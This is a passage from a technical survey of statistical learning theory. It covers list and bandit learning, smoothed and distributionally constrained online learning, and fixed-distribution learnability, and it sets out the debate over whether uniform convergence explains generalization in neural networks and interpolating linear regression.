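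Pabbaraju's theorem also covers learners that output a list of $\ell$ labels, counted as correct if it contains the true label. Such a learner can succeed where no single-label learner does. For example, if the class consists of all functions from an infinite set to the labels $a$ and $b$, the list $\{a,b\}$ is always correct. The dimension $\mathrm{DS}_\ell$ is defined by pseudo-cubes in which, for every pattern and every point, at least $\ell$ other patterns differ from it only at that point. Noiseless list learning needs order $(\mathrm{DS}_\ell+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples, with no extra factor for the length of the list. With noise, the length does add a factor, and the Natarajan term becomes $\ell\cdot\mathrm{Nat}_\ell/\varepsilon^2$.

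These results assume that each example has one correct label. If an example can have more than one, the natural extension of the DS dimension no longer characterises learnability for countably many labels. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) replaces it with a new quantity, the packed dimension.

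## Other kinds of feedback and data

So far, the learners mostly saw the correct label of every example, and their data came either from one unknown distribution or from an unrestricted adversary. Under other assumptions, a class can satisfy uniform convergence and still be impossible to learn.

### Hearing only whether the answer was right

An advertiser who finds out whether a visitor clicked on an advert, but not which other advert would have worked, is learning from bandit feedback. Raman, Raman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* that every class learnable with this feedback satisfies sequential uniform convergence, but that some classes satisfying it are not learnable with this feedback.

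Their counterexample has a single point and, for every natural number $a$, a function that labels the point $a$. With full information, the learner makes at most one mistake on realizable data. With bandit feedback, suppose the adversary picks the correct label at random from a million labels and keeps it for 1,000 rounds. Each wrong guess rules out only one label, so the learner is right in round $t$ with probability at most $t/1{,}000{,}000$. It makes more than 999 mistakes on average, while one of the functions makes none. For longer games the adversary uses more labels, so every learner's worst-case regret grows linearly with $T$.

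Sequential uniform convergence nevertheless holds. The sequential graph dimension is 1, because only one function is right on any given example. The Rademacher complexity can also be bounded directly. Let $S_a$ be the sum of the signs in the rounds with label $a$. The signed loss of the function $a$ is $\sum_t\sigma_t-S_a$, and $\sum_t\sigma_t$ is zero on average. The cross terms in the squares also average to zero, so

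$$\mathbb E\sum_a S_a^2=T .$$

The largest $|S_a|$ is therefore at most $\sqrt T$ on average, and the sequential complexity is at most $1/\sqrt T$, or 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. So average losses are reliable for all the functions at once, but a bandit learner can't compute them, because a wrong guess doesn't reveal which of the other functions were right.

The converse direction holds because bandit learnability limits the number of labels at each point. If the class uses $C$ different labels at some point, an adversary that always shows this point can force $(C-1)/2$ mistakes on average, given at least $C$ rounds. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that is about 25,000 mistakes, compared with one under full information. A learnable class must therefore use at most $C$ labels at every point, for some fixed $C$. Renaming the labels at each point as $1,\dots,C$ does not change which predictions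 are right, so the class behaves like one with $C$ labels. Its Littlestone dimension $d_L$ is finite because a class that is learnable with bandit feedback is also learnable with full information. With finitely many labels, a finite $d_L$ implies sequential uniform convergence.

Raman and colleagues show that finite $C$ and $d_L$ are also sufficient. A deterministic learner then makes $O(d_L\,C\log C)$ mistakes on realizable data. With noisy labels, the regret is $O(\sqrt{d_L\,C\,T\log(TC)})$, even if the label set as a whole is infinite.

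Bandit feedback also puts the functions $h_A$ out of reach, because infinitely many sets contain any given point.

### Points revealed in advance

Suppose instead that the learner knows all $T$ points in advance and sees the correct label after each prediction. With two labels, a class is learnable in this game exactly when its VC dimension is finite, so ordinary uniform convergence is again equivalent to learnability. Thresholds are not learnable in the usual game, but here a learner can make at most 13 mistakes on 10,000 points.

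With infinitely many labels, ordinary uniform convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for learnability. The functions $h_A$ show that it is not necessary. *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* gives a class that has uniform convergence but cannot be learned. The example uses an infinite binary tree in which every edge has its own label. The points are the levels of the tree, and each function follows one branch and gives every level the label of the edge it takes there. From one label, the learner can therefore work out every turn above it but none below. If the levels arrive from the top down and the adversary chooses each turn by a coin toss, any learner is wrong in at least half the rounds on average, even though it knows the order of the levels.

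The same class is easy to learn from random data. The deepest label in the sample determines the labels at all levels above it, so a learner that predicts from that label can err only on a new point deeper than all $n$ sampled points. This has probability at most $1/(n+1)$. The graph dimension is 1, because a function with the correct label at the deeper of two levels must also have the correct label at the other, and so uniform convergence holds.

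### Points with some randomness

Smoothed online learning weakens the adversary by forcing it to draw each point at random. A base distribution $\mu$ and a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 are fixed, and the adversary may draw $x_t$ only from distributions $\nu_t$ with

$$\nu_t(A)\le\mu(A)/\sigma\quad\text{for every set }A.$$

With $\sigma=1$ every point comes from $\mu$, and as $\sigma$ goes to 0 the restriction disappears. Suppose $\mu$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, $\sigma=0.01$, and an adversary plays binary search against thresholds. After fourteen halvings, the next point falls in the remaining interval with probability at most 0.6 per cent, so the adversary can rarely continue the search, and the class becomes learnable. Earlier work had shown that smoothed data makes learnable all classes of finite VC dimension and all bounded real-valued classes with finite fat-shattering dimension at every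 scale, so smoothed online learning seemed to be as easy as batch learning.

*Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) shows that this fails with infinitely many labels. Each function in its example is defined by a finite list of distinct numbers in $[0,1]$ and a string of equally many bits. The function labels the $t$-th number on the list with the whole list and the first $t$ bits, and it labels every other point with the list and a star. For the list $(0.2,\,0.7,\,0.5)$ and the bits 101, the labels at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 contain the bits 1, 10 and 101.

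A batch learner keeps the example with the longest string and fills in the remaining bits with zeros. As with the tree, it errs on a new point only if that point's string is longer than every string in the sample, so its expected error on realizable data is at most $1/(n+1)$, or about 2 per cent after 50 examples. The graph dimension is again 1, so uniform convergence also holds.

In the online game, the adversary draws $T$ points uniformly, which is allowed even for $\sigma=1$. It uses these points, in the order drawn, as the list and chooses each bit by a fair coin toss. The label in round $t$ reveals the first $t$ bits but not the next one, so any learner errs with probability at least one half in every round. The function with this list and these bits makes no mistakes, so the expected regret is at least $T/2$. In a batch sample, the test point is equally likely to be anywhere in the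 order, and usually the label of a later point has already revealed the test point's bits. In the online game, the points arrive in the order that reveals the least.

This adversary chooses the labels after seeing all the points, including future ones. It is not known whether the separation still holds if each label may depend only on the points drawn so far. The separation also needs a very large number of labels. Linear regret is possible with about $2^{T\log T}$ labels, but for batch learnable classes the regret is sublinear in $T$ if the logarithm of the number of labels is.

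### What restores learnability

Raman and colleagues show that a class is learnable on smoothed data if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$, the expected size of its smallest cover on smoothed points stays below some number $C_\varepsilon$, however many points are drawn. A cover here is a set of predictors such that every member of the class agrees with at least one of them on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points.

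The learner picks a finite set of representatives that covers the class under $\mu$ and combines them with exponential weights. Any fixed member disagrees with its representative with probability at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$ per round. However, the best member in hindsight depends on the points, so the proof needs a bound on the number of disagreements for all members at once. That is uniform convergence for the sets on which two predictors disagree, and the condition supplies it. The resulting regret is at most

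$$6\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon T}{\sigma}+\sqrt{T\log C_{\varepsilon^2}}\Big).$$

With finitely many labels, every batch learnable class meets the condition. The class of lists and bits does not, because functions with different lists disagree at every point. But the condition is not necessary, since the constant functions above also disagree everywhere and are learnable with full information.

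Covering the class under $\mu$ alone is not enough. Let $\mu$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let the class consist of the indicators of all finite subsets of $[0,1]$. Any two indicators agree with probability one, so one representative covers the class. But if the adversary draws points uniformly and labels them by coin tosses, every learner errs in half the rounds on average, while the indicator of the set of points labelled 1 makes no mistakes. Every member of the class has an expected loss of $1/2$ under this distribution, so a batch learner that always predicts 0 has no excess loss. Regret, however, compares the learner with the member that did best on the observed points, and without uniform convergence that member's observed loss can be far below its expected loss. The class of indicators of finite sets of rational numbers also has infinite VC dimension, but the random points are irrational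 with probability one, so the condition holds with $C_\varepsilon=1$.

### The weakest restriction on the adversary

Smoothness is a stronger condition than online learning requires. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, let the adversary draw points from any distribution in a given family, and characterise the families that make a particular class learnable. For linear classifiers and some other classes, the learner does not need to know the family. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, determine which families make every two-label class of finite VC dimension learnable.

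The answer is the families for which some base distribution $\mu_0$ and some function $\rho$, with $\rho(s)\to0$ as $s\to0$, satisfy

$$\mu(A)\le\rho(\mu_0(A))$$

for every set $A$ and every distribution $\mu$ in the family. Ordinary smoothness is the case $\rho(s)=s/\sigma$. The distribution on $[0,1]$ with density $1/(2\sqrt x)$ is not smooth relative to the uniform one for any $\sigma$, because it gives an interval of length $\ell$ at 0 the probability $\sqrt\ell$, but it satisfies the weaker condition with $\rho(s)=\sqrt s$.

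The condition is necessary. If it fails, then for some $\varepsilon>0$ there are infinitely many disjoint regions, each of which the adversary can hit with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Blanchard and colleagues index these regions by the rational numbers and take thresholds in that order. The adversary can then run a binary search over the regions. It hits the region it wants in only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds, but this still forces a number of mistakes proportional to $\varepsilon T$. Learning thresholds under every possible ordering of the points is therefore as demanding as learning every class of finite VC dimension.

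The number $N(\varepsilon)$ of disjoint regions that the adversary can each hit with probability $\varepsilon$ also determines how much it can gain. If the learner knows the family, its regret on a class of VC dimension $d$ is at most of order

$$\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\Big(\sqrt{dT\ln(T\,N(\varepsilon))}+\varepsilon T\Big).$$

For $\sigma$-smooth data, $N(\varepsilon)$ is at most $1/(\sigma\varepsilon)$, because each region must have probability at least $\sigma\varepsilon$ under $\mu$. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 530 for $\sigma=\varepsilon=0.01$, $d=1$ and 10,000 rounds.

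ERM learns every such class online from realizable data without knowing the family, although an unrestricted adversary can make it fail even on thresholds. ERM's guarantee is weaker because $N(\varepsilon)$ appears outside the logarithm. Blanchard and colleagues prove that differentially private algorithms, whose output distribution barely changes when one example changes, can learn all these classes from batch data exactly when the family meets the same condition.

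### A known distribution

If the learner knows the distribution $P$ of the points and lacks only the labels, batch learning no longer requires uniform convergence, even with two labels. For example, when the class consists of the finite sets and $P$ is uniform, always predicting "not in the set" is enough. Benedek and Itai (1991), in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions*, showed that a class is instead learnable under $P$ if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, it has finitely many members such that every member is within distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The distance between two predictors is the probability under $P$ that they disagree.

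The learner runs ERM on a finite cover instead of the whole class. Some member of the cover is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the target. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) gives a short proof that, with enough examples, this member disagrees with fewer than $2\varepsilon/3$ of the labels, while every member further than $\varepsilon$ from the target disagrees with more. The argument compares sample averages with expectations only for the $N$ members of the cover. *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (Kulkarni, 1989) gives a sufficient sample size of $(32/\varepsilon)\ln(N/\delta)$, or about 6,300 examples for a cover of 1,000 members, an error of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence. At least about $\log_2 N$ examples are necessary, where $N$ is now the size of the smallest cover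 at the coarser scale $2\varepsilon$, because each label provides at most one bit of information.

ERM can fail if it runs over the full class instead of the cover. Kulkarni's example is the class of finite sets together with the whole interval $[0,1]$. If the target is the whole interval, every label is 1, and the finite set of sampled points fits the sample perfectly but has a true error of 1. A cover needs only two members, the whole interval and any one finite set, and the learner can choose between them from a single example.

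Some classes are not learnable even when the distribution is known. One is the class of all measurable subsets of $[0,1]$ under the uniform distribution. It contains, for each $k$, the set of numbers whose $k$-th binary digit is 1. Any two of these sets disagree with probability $1/2$, so the class has no finite cover for $\varepsilon$ below $1/4$.

Benedek and Itai conjectured that if the learner knows only that the distribution belongs to a given family, it is enough for learning that every distribution in the family has covers of a common size. According to *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023), Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues disproved this. Different distributions may need different covers, and the learner does not know which to use. The condition of Blanchard and colleagues avoids this problem because it is equivalent to requiring that every class of finite VC dimension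 have a single finite cover that works for the whole family.

### Estimators other than the sample average

Uniform convergence concerns one estimate of the expected loss, the sample average. Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025), in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, ask when some estimator, not necessarily this one, can approximate the expected losses of all members of a class at once. For a countable class with losses 0 and 1, each example gives an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, with one entry per member of the class. The learner must estimate the mean of every entry so that the largest error goes to zero.

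Suppose the entries are infinitely many independent fair coins. After $n$ examples, each coin has shown only ones with probability $2^{-n}$, so almost surely some coin has done so. That coin's sample average is 1 but its mean is $1/2$, so the largest error of the sample averages is $1/2$ for every $n$. If the coins are known to be fair, an estimator can output $1/2$ for all of them and make no error.

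This estimator works because the collection of possible distributions has only one member. Devale and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists whenever the possible mean sequences are separable, meaning that for every $\varepsilon$ some countable list contains a sequence within $\varepsilon$ of each of them in every entry. The estimator goes down the list and stops at the first sequence that differs from the sample averages by at most

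$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{3\ln n/n}$$

in each of the first $n$ entries. For 10,000 examples, the square root is about 0.053. By Hoeffding's inequality, the first $n$ averages are all this accurate with probability at least $1-2/n^5$, so the estimator does not reject the first good sequence on the list. Every sequence before it is off by more than $\varepsilon$ in some entry. There are finitely many of these, so once $n$ is large enough to include those entries and to measure them accurately, the estimator rejects them all. Repeating the procedure with $\varepsilon=1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$ brings the largest error to zero.

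Some restriction on the distributions is necessary. No estimator succeeds on infinitely many independent coins if each may have mean $1/3$ or $2/3$. Suppose each mean is chosen independently, with equal probability for the two values. After any $n$ examples, each value still has probability at least $1/(1+2^n)$ for every coin. Since there are infinitely many coins, the estimate is almost surely wrong by at least $1/6$ for some coin.

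Separability is not necessary, however. If every entry has mean 0 or 1, there are uncountably many possible sequences, all far apart, but a single example identifies the true sequence. The unlearnable coins also become learnable if each comes with an extra entry that is always 1 when the coin's mean is $2/3$ and always 0 when it is $1/3$. As with the functions $h_A$, extra information in the data makes learning possible even though the averages do not converge uniformly.

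In a more surprising example, the entries form an infinite binary tree, with mean $2/3$ along one unknown branch and $1/3$ everywhere else. No finite amount of data determines the mean of an individual entry, but the average along a whole branch equals $2/3$ only for the correct branch. No necessary and sufficient condition is yet known.

The separability theorem allows the speed of convergence to depend on the true distribution, whereas uniform convergence as defined here requires the same rate for every distribution. Devale and colleagues obtain a common rate if finitely many sequences are enough for every $\varepsilon$. They suggest that a learner could minimise such estimates instead of the average loss, as an alternative to ERM for problems where sample averages are misleading.

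## Neural networks and linear predictors that fit their training data

Even where uniform convergence is necessary for learnability, it may not explain why a particular training method works on a particular source of data, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether it explains the success of large networks. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite evidence on both sides and write that the answer "remains unclear after much investigation".

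In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found experimentally that networks used in practice can fit randomly labelled data perfectly, even though the same networks predict well when trained on the real labels. A class that fits every labelling of the training points has the largest possible Rademacher complexity on them, so uniform convergence over everything a network can compute gives a vacuous bound. Theorists therefore turned to smaller classes, such as networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, and looked for bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number.

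### Bounds that grow with the data

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using SGD with a step size of 0.1 and one image per step. They stopped when 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The margin is the network's score for the correct digit minus its highest score for any other digit. Using the same stopping rule for every training set size makes the networks comparable.

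The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. They compared this with two bounds from 2017, one by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues and one by Peter Bartlett and colleagues. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the network and the inputs, the first is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ \prod_{j=1}^{5}\|W_j\|_{\mathrm{op}}\ \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{\|W_j-Z_j\|_{\mathrm{HS}}^2}{\|W_j\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2}\Big)^{1/2},$$

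where $\gamma$ is the margin, $W_j$ is the trained weight matrix of layer $j$ and $Z_j$ is its random starting value. The two norms are the operator norm and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm.

The product of the operator norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like $n^{0.4}$. If all five layers' operator norms grow at the same rate, each grows like $n^{0.2}$, so the bound should grow like $n^{1+0.4-0.2-0.5}=n^{0.7}$. Nagarajan and Kolter measured growth of at least $n^{0.68}$ for both bounds. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls by a factor of about 3.3 while the bounds rise by a factor of about 6.6.

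A cruder bound, depth times width divided by $\sqrt n$, does shrink as $n$ grows. For this network and 60,000 images it is about 21, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It would fall to 1 at about 26 million images.

Measuring distance from a better centre than the starting weights does not help, because two networks that began with the same weights and trained on separate samples also ended up further apart as $n$ grew. The bounds improved when SGD used larger batches, so the growth depends on the training method.

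### A predictor that fails on its mirrored sample

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was at fault, and they constructed a linear problem to show why. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each point has a signal part, $2yu$ for a fixed vector $u$ of length $1/\sqrt n$, and a Gaussian noise part with $D$ coordinates, each of variance $32/D$. The squared length of the noise is therefore close to 32. The learner starts from zero and takes one gradient step per example, which gives the weights $w=\sum_i y_ix_i$. It predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$.

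Suppose there are $n=1{,}000$ examples and $D=1{,}000{,}000$ noise coordinates. The prediction is right when the score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive. The signal always contributes 4 to the score. On a new point, the noise in $x$ is independent of the noise in $w$, and it contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. On a training point $x_i$, the weights contain $y_ix_i$, so the noise in $x_i$ contributes its squared length.

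| Point | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New point | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training point | 4 | about +32 | about 36 |
| Training point with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The predictor fits the training data perfectly and has an error of about 4 in 100,000 on new data. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training point and keep the signal and the label, the predictor gets every point wrong. The noise distribution is symmetric, so this mirrored sample is as likely as the original.

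One could hope to save uniform convergence by shrinking the class until it contains only the predictors that training produces. To make the class as small as possible, choose a set $\mathcal T$ of typical samples that has probability at least $1-\delta$, keep only the outputs $A(S')$ of the learner on those samples, and consider the gap

$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal T}\ \sup_{S'\in\mathcal T}\ \big|L_S(A(S'))-L_D(A(S'))\big| .$$

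No uniform convergence bound for this learner and this distribution can be smaller than the best choice of $\mathcal T$ allows. If $\delta\le1/4$, then for any choice of $\mathcal T$, a random sample lies in $\mathcal T$ with probability at least $3/4$, and so does its mirror image, so both lie in $\mathcal T$ with probability at least $1/2$. Therefore $\mathcal T$ contains some sample together with its mirror image. The predictor trained on that sample has an average loss of 1 on the mirror image and an expected loss of nearly 0, so the gap is nearly 1.

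Discarding unusual samples does not help, because each predictor has its own bad sample that is otherwise ordinary, and the quarter of samples we may discard must be the same for every predictor. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for any $\varepsilon>0$ the gap between sample error and true error is at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $D$ exceeds $n$ by a logarithmic factor, even if every predictor has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$.

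The usual bound for linear predictors also doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. It is the length of $w$ times the typical length of $x$, divided by the product of the margin and $\sqrt n$. Here $w$ has length about $6\sqrt n$, $x$ has length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the bound is about 0.94 for every $n$, before any constants.

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in a trained network. Their points lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each point's label is the sphere it lies on. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units on $n$ points, for $n$ between 4,096 and 65,536, and its test error fell like $n^{-0.5}$. To build the bad sample, they moved every training point radially to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new sample has the same distribution as the old one, but the network misclassified every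 point in it. Each moved point is 0.1 away from a training point with the opposite label, whereas a random new point is about 1.4 away from nearly all the training points.

They conjecture that SGD often finds networks like this, with a decision boundary that is simple overall but has small distortions near the training data. Their results do not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

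### The side of the gap that matters

The gap in these examples is harmless, since the predictor does badly on the mirrored sample but well on new data. ERM could fail with the functions $h_A$ because the bad member fit the sample perfectly and was wrong on nearly everything else. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that a guarantee of good performance needs only that bad predictors are unlikely to do well on the sample.

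Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they argue that existing proofs bound the gap in both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one direction, are nearly vacuous on their examples too. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to predictors drawn at random from a distribution the learner chooses, and they loosen as that distribution moves away from one fixed before the data arrived.

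No argument like theirs can rule out one-sided bounds. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) explains why. Let $\mathcal T$ contain only the samples on which the learner's output has an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$. If the learner succeeds, this set has high probability. Every predictor that the learner outputs on a sample in $\mathcal T$ then has an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$, so its expected loss cannot exceed its average loss by more than $\varepsilon$. Using this bound to explain the learner's success is circular, because one must already know that the learner succeeds to choose $\mathcal T$. A useful one-sided bound would need a class that can be described without that knowledge.

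### Replacing the trained predictor with a simpler one

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the class of trained predictors may lack uniform convergence and apply the method to a different predictor. For any surrogate $Q$, the gap of the trained predictor $h$ splits into three parts:

$$L_D(h)-L_S(h)=\big(L_D(h)-L_D(Q)\big)+\big(L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)\big)+\big(L_S(Q)-L_S(h)\big).$$

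If $Q$ comes from a class with uniform convergence, the middle term is small. The other two terms measure how differently $h$ and $Q$ behave, one on new data and the other on the sample.

Their example isolates the mirrored-sample effect. The points are strings of 40 random bits. The learner mislabels only the complements of training strings (the strings with every bit flipped) that are not themselves in the sample. With 1,000 examples there are at most 1,000 such complements among about $10^{12}$ strings, so the true error is at most one in a billion. But the sample of complements is as likely as the original, and the learner mislabels every string in it unless the original contains a complementary pair. Two-sided uniform convergence therefore fails for the class of trained predictors, as in the linear example.

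The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of every training string and predicts as if they had been redrawn at random. Its average true error is the same as the original learner's. On the complement of a training string, it errs only if the redrawn bits match the originals, which has probability $2^{-k}$, or about one in a million for $k=20$, so its error on the bad sample is small. The class of surrogates has uniform convergence, and the resulting bound on the expected gap of the original learner is about 0.7 per cent for $k=20$ and below 0.001 per cent for $k=30$.

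This bound is far weaker than the direct count of one in a billion, so the surrogate was not needed in this example. The choice of surrogate also carries some risk of circularity. A surrogate that keeps no information about the sample trivially has uniform convergence, because it is always the same random predictor, and one that keeps all the information is the original predictor. Negrea and colleagues look for a useful surrogate between these extremes, but nobody has a general method that is guaranteed to find one for a trained network.

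### Fitting noise in linear regression

Linear regression is a better test because the learner can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. Zhou and colleagues study a version in which each point has a few signal coordinates with variance 1 and a very large number $d_J$ of junk coordinates with variance $\lambda/d_J$ each. The label is a linear function of the signal plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The loss is the squared error, so no predictor has an expected loss below $\sigma^2$. The learner chooses the shortest weight vector that fits the sample exactly.

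For $n=10{,}000$, $\lambda=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the junk part of each training point has a squared length of about 100 and is nearly perpendicular to the others. To fit a noise value $\varepsilon_i$, the learner can add $\varepsilon_i/100$ times the junk part of $x_i$ to its weights, which hardly changes its other predictions. This adds $\varepsilon_i^2/100$ to the squared length of the weights, so fitting all the noise takes a squared length of about $\sigma^2n/\lambda=100$. With $d_J=10^8$, these junk weights add a variance of 0.0001 to the prediction at a new point. The expected loss therefore approaches the minimum of 1 as $n$ grows, provided $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $n$.

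The class of all weight vectors up to this length is too large for uniform convergence. In some directions the sample variance differs from the true variance by about $\sqrt{\lambda/n}=0.1$, and multiplying by a squared length of 100 gives a gap of about 10 between training error and true error. As $n/\lambda$ grows, the largest gap grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues proved this for the two-sided gap and conjectured it for the one-sided gap, which Ebtekar and colleagues proved in 2026. In their proof, the predictors with a large gap use the junk coordinates to cancel part of the signal on the training points, but this cancellation fails on new points.

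The mirror argument shows that the smaller class of typical outputs fails. Suppose there are no signal coordinates. If we reverse all the junk coordinates and keep the labels, the learner's new weights predict $-y_i$ at the original point $x_i$. Their average squared loss on the original sample is therefore $4\sigma^2$, but their expected loss is only $\sigma^2$, so the two-sided gap is at least $3\sigma^2$. The learner's average loss is 0 and its expected loss is $\sigma^2$, so a bound that explained its success would have to be $\sigma^2$. The same holds for many other ways of choosing weights that fit the data perfectly, including choosing those with the smallest sum of absolute values.

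Negrea and colleagues analyze this kind of regression using a surrogate predictor fitted to the same points with the noise removed from the labels. The class of these surrogates has uniform convergence under the conditions that Bartlett and colleagues established for benign overfitting. Uniform convergence does not cover the error added by fitting the noise, which Negrea and colleagues bound with the random matrix methods of Bartlett and colleagues.

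### Predictors with zero training error

The bad predictors in a ball of short weight vectors have large errors on the training data, so the learner would never choose them. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider only short weight vectors that fit the sample exactly. This class depends on the sample, but Valiant's original theory of learning without noise already used the same idea, since it needs to control only the predictors with no errors on the sample.

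In the example above, the largest expected loss among the exact fits whose length is at most $\alpha$ times the minimum approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. The difference between any exact fit and the shortest one has no effect on the training points, so it lies in directions that the sample does not cover. The variance of new data in those directions is at most about $\lambda/n=0.01$. An exact fit that is 20 per cent longer than the shortest one has a squared length of 144 instead of 100, so its expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most about $44\times0.01=0.44$.

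For $\alpha=1$, the result explains the learner's success. It also covers training methods that find a short exact fit but not the shortest one. Neither shortness nor an exact fit is enough alone, since some short weight vectors have large gaps and some long exact fits predict badly.

An exact answer required new proofs. An earlier theorem by Srebro and colleagues gives a bound of the right form, proportional to the squared length of the weights times the squared length of the data, divided by $n$. But the coefficient in its proof is as large as $200{,}000\log^3n$, which exceeds 100 million for 10,000 examples, and the explanation requires a coefficient of 1. In a 2019 talk quoted by Zhou and colleagues, Mikhail Belkin said there was "no reason" such tight bounds should exist.

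Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the tight bound for Gaussian data with any covariance. With high probability, every exact fit of length at most $B$ satisfies

$$L_D(w)\ \le\ (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{n},$$

where $\gamma$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, provided that $B$ is at least the length of the true weights. In the example, $B^2$ and $\mathbb E\|x\|^2$ are both about 100, so apart from the factor $1+\gamma$ the bound is about 1, which is the level of the noise. A second theorem bounds the length of the shortest exact fit, and together they recover the main conditions for benign overfitting that Bartlett and colleagues had found by analysing the learner directly. Most of the variation may lie in a small number of directions, compared with $n$, but the rest must spread over many more than $n$ directions and have a small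 total relative to $n$.

The theorem also applies to an arbitrary set of weight vectors, with the square of the set's Gaussian width replacing $B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2$. The Gaussian width is the average, over random Gaussian vectors rescaled to account for the covariance of the data, of the largest inner product between the random vector and a member of the set. Koehler and colleagues used this general form to prove that the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights can also succeed in some settings.

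These results are about large samples. The constants in the more precise version of the bound may be as large as 66, in which case the bound at 95 per cent confidence applies only to samples of more than 13,000 examples. The proof also relies on Gaussian data, although Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the result should not hold much more widely.

### Bounds that use only the predictor or the sample

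Bartlett and Long study bounds for linear regression with the smallest-norm exact fit that depend only on the trained predictor, the sample size and the confidence level. They assume that each bound holds for a broad family of distributions and does not get much worse when the sample at most doubles. Any such bound, however it is proved, is loose for some well-behaved distributions. The learner's excess loss on these distributions is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, but for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

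The proof compares two sources of data. The first source draws a fixed list of, say, 10,000 points from a Gaussian distribution, and each example is a random point from this list with a fresh noisy label. After about 10,000 examples, 37 per cent of the points have appeared exactly once. The learner copies the one noisy label it saw at each of these points, so its expected squared loss there is $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. Its excess loss is therefore at least $0.37\sigma^2$, and a valid bound must be at least that large.

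The second source never repeats a point, and the learner does well on it. Bartlett and Long choose its labels so that a sample has the same distribution as a sample from the first source after repeated points are merged and their labels averaged. The learner's output depends only on the merged data, so both sources produce the same predictors with the same probabilities. A bound that depends only on the predictor and the sample size is therefore nearly as large on the second source as on the first. The condition on doubling accounts for the drop in the number of examples caused by merging.

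Koehler and colleagues argue that Bartlett and Long's result does not contradict their own theorem, because it rules out only bounds that cannot use the training error. When a point repeats with different noisy labels, no function fits all of them, so the training error is zero only on the second source.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, allow a bound to use the entire training set as well as the predictor. The title answers a 2020 study by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, who tested more than a dozen proposed bounds on networks and found that none was tight in every case. Suppose a class can label 1,000 photographs in every possible way, and the learner sees 500 random ones. Compare two situations:

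- The learner ignores its data and always outputs the same labelling $h$, which happens to be the true one. Its error is 0.
- The true labelling is random, and the learner outputs a random labelling that fits the sample. It is wrong on about half of the unseen photographs, so its error is at least about 25 per cent.

In both cases, someone who has only the sample and the output sees a random labelling that fits the sample, so any estimate of the error must be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for every class whose VC dimension $d$ is at least twice the sample size, this happens for about half of the combinations of learner and labelling that they consider.

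A bound may also use a full description of the learning algorithm, but the error of an algorithm that does well on some problems can still be unpredictable. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with functions of the form $a_1x_1+\dots+a_dx_d$ modulo 11, any two of which disagree on ten elevenths of all inputs, or about 91 per cent. The algorithm sees $n<d$ examples and prefers functions from a fixed family with $n$ free coefficients. On about 90 per cent of samples, exactly one member of this family fits, whatever the labels are. On these samples, the algorithm finds the true function and has zero error if that function belongs to the family. Otherwise it still fits the sample perfectly, but its error is 91 per cent. They prove that any estimate of the error is off by at least 0.45 with a probability above 0.4.

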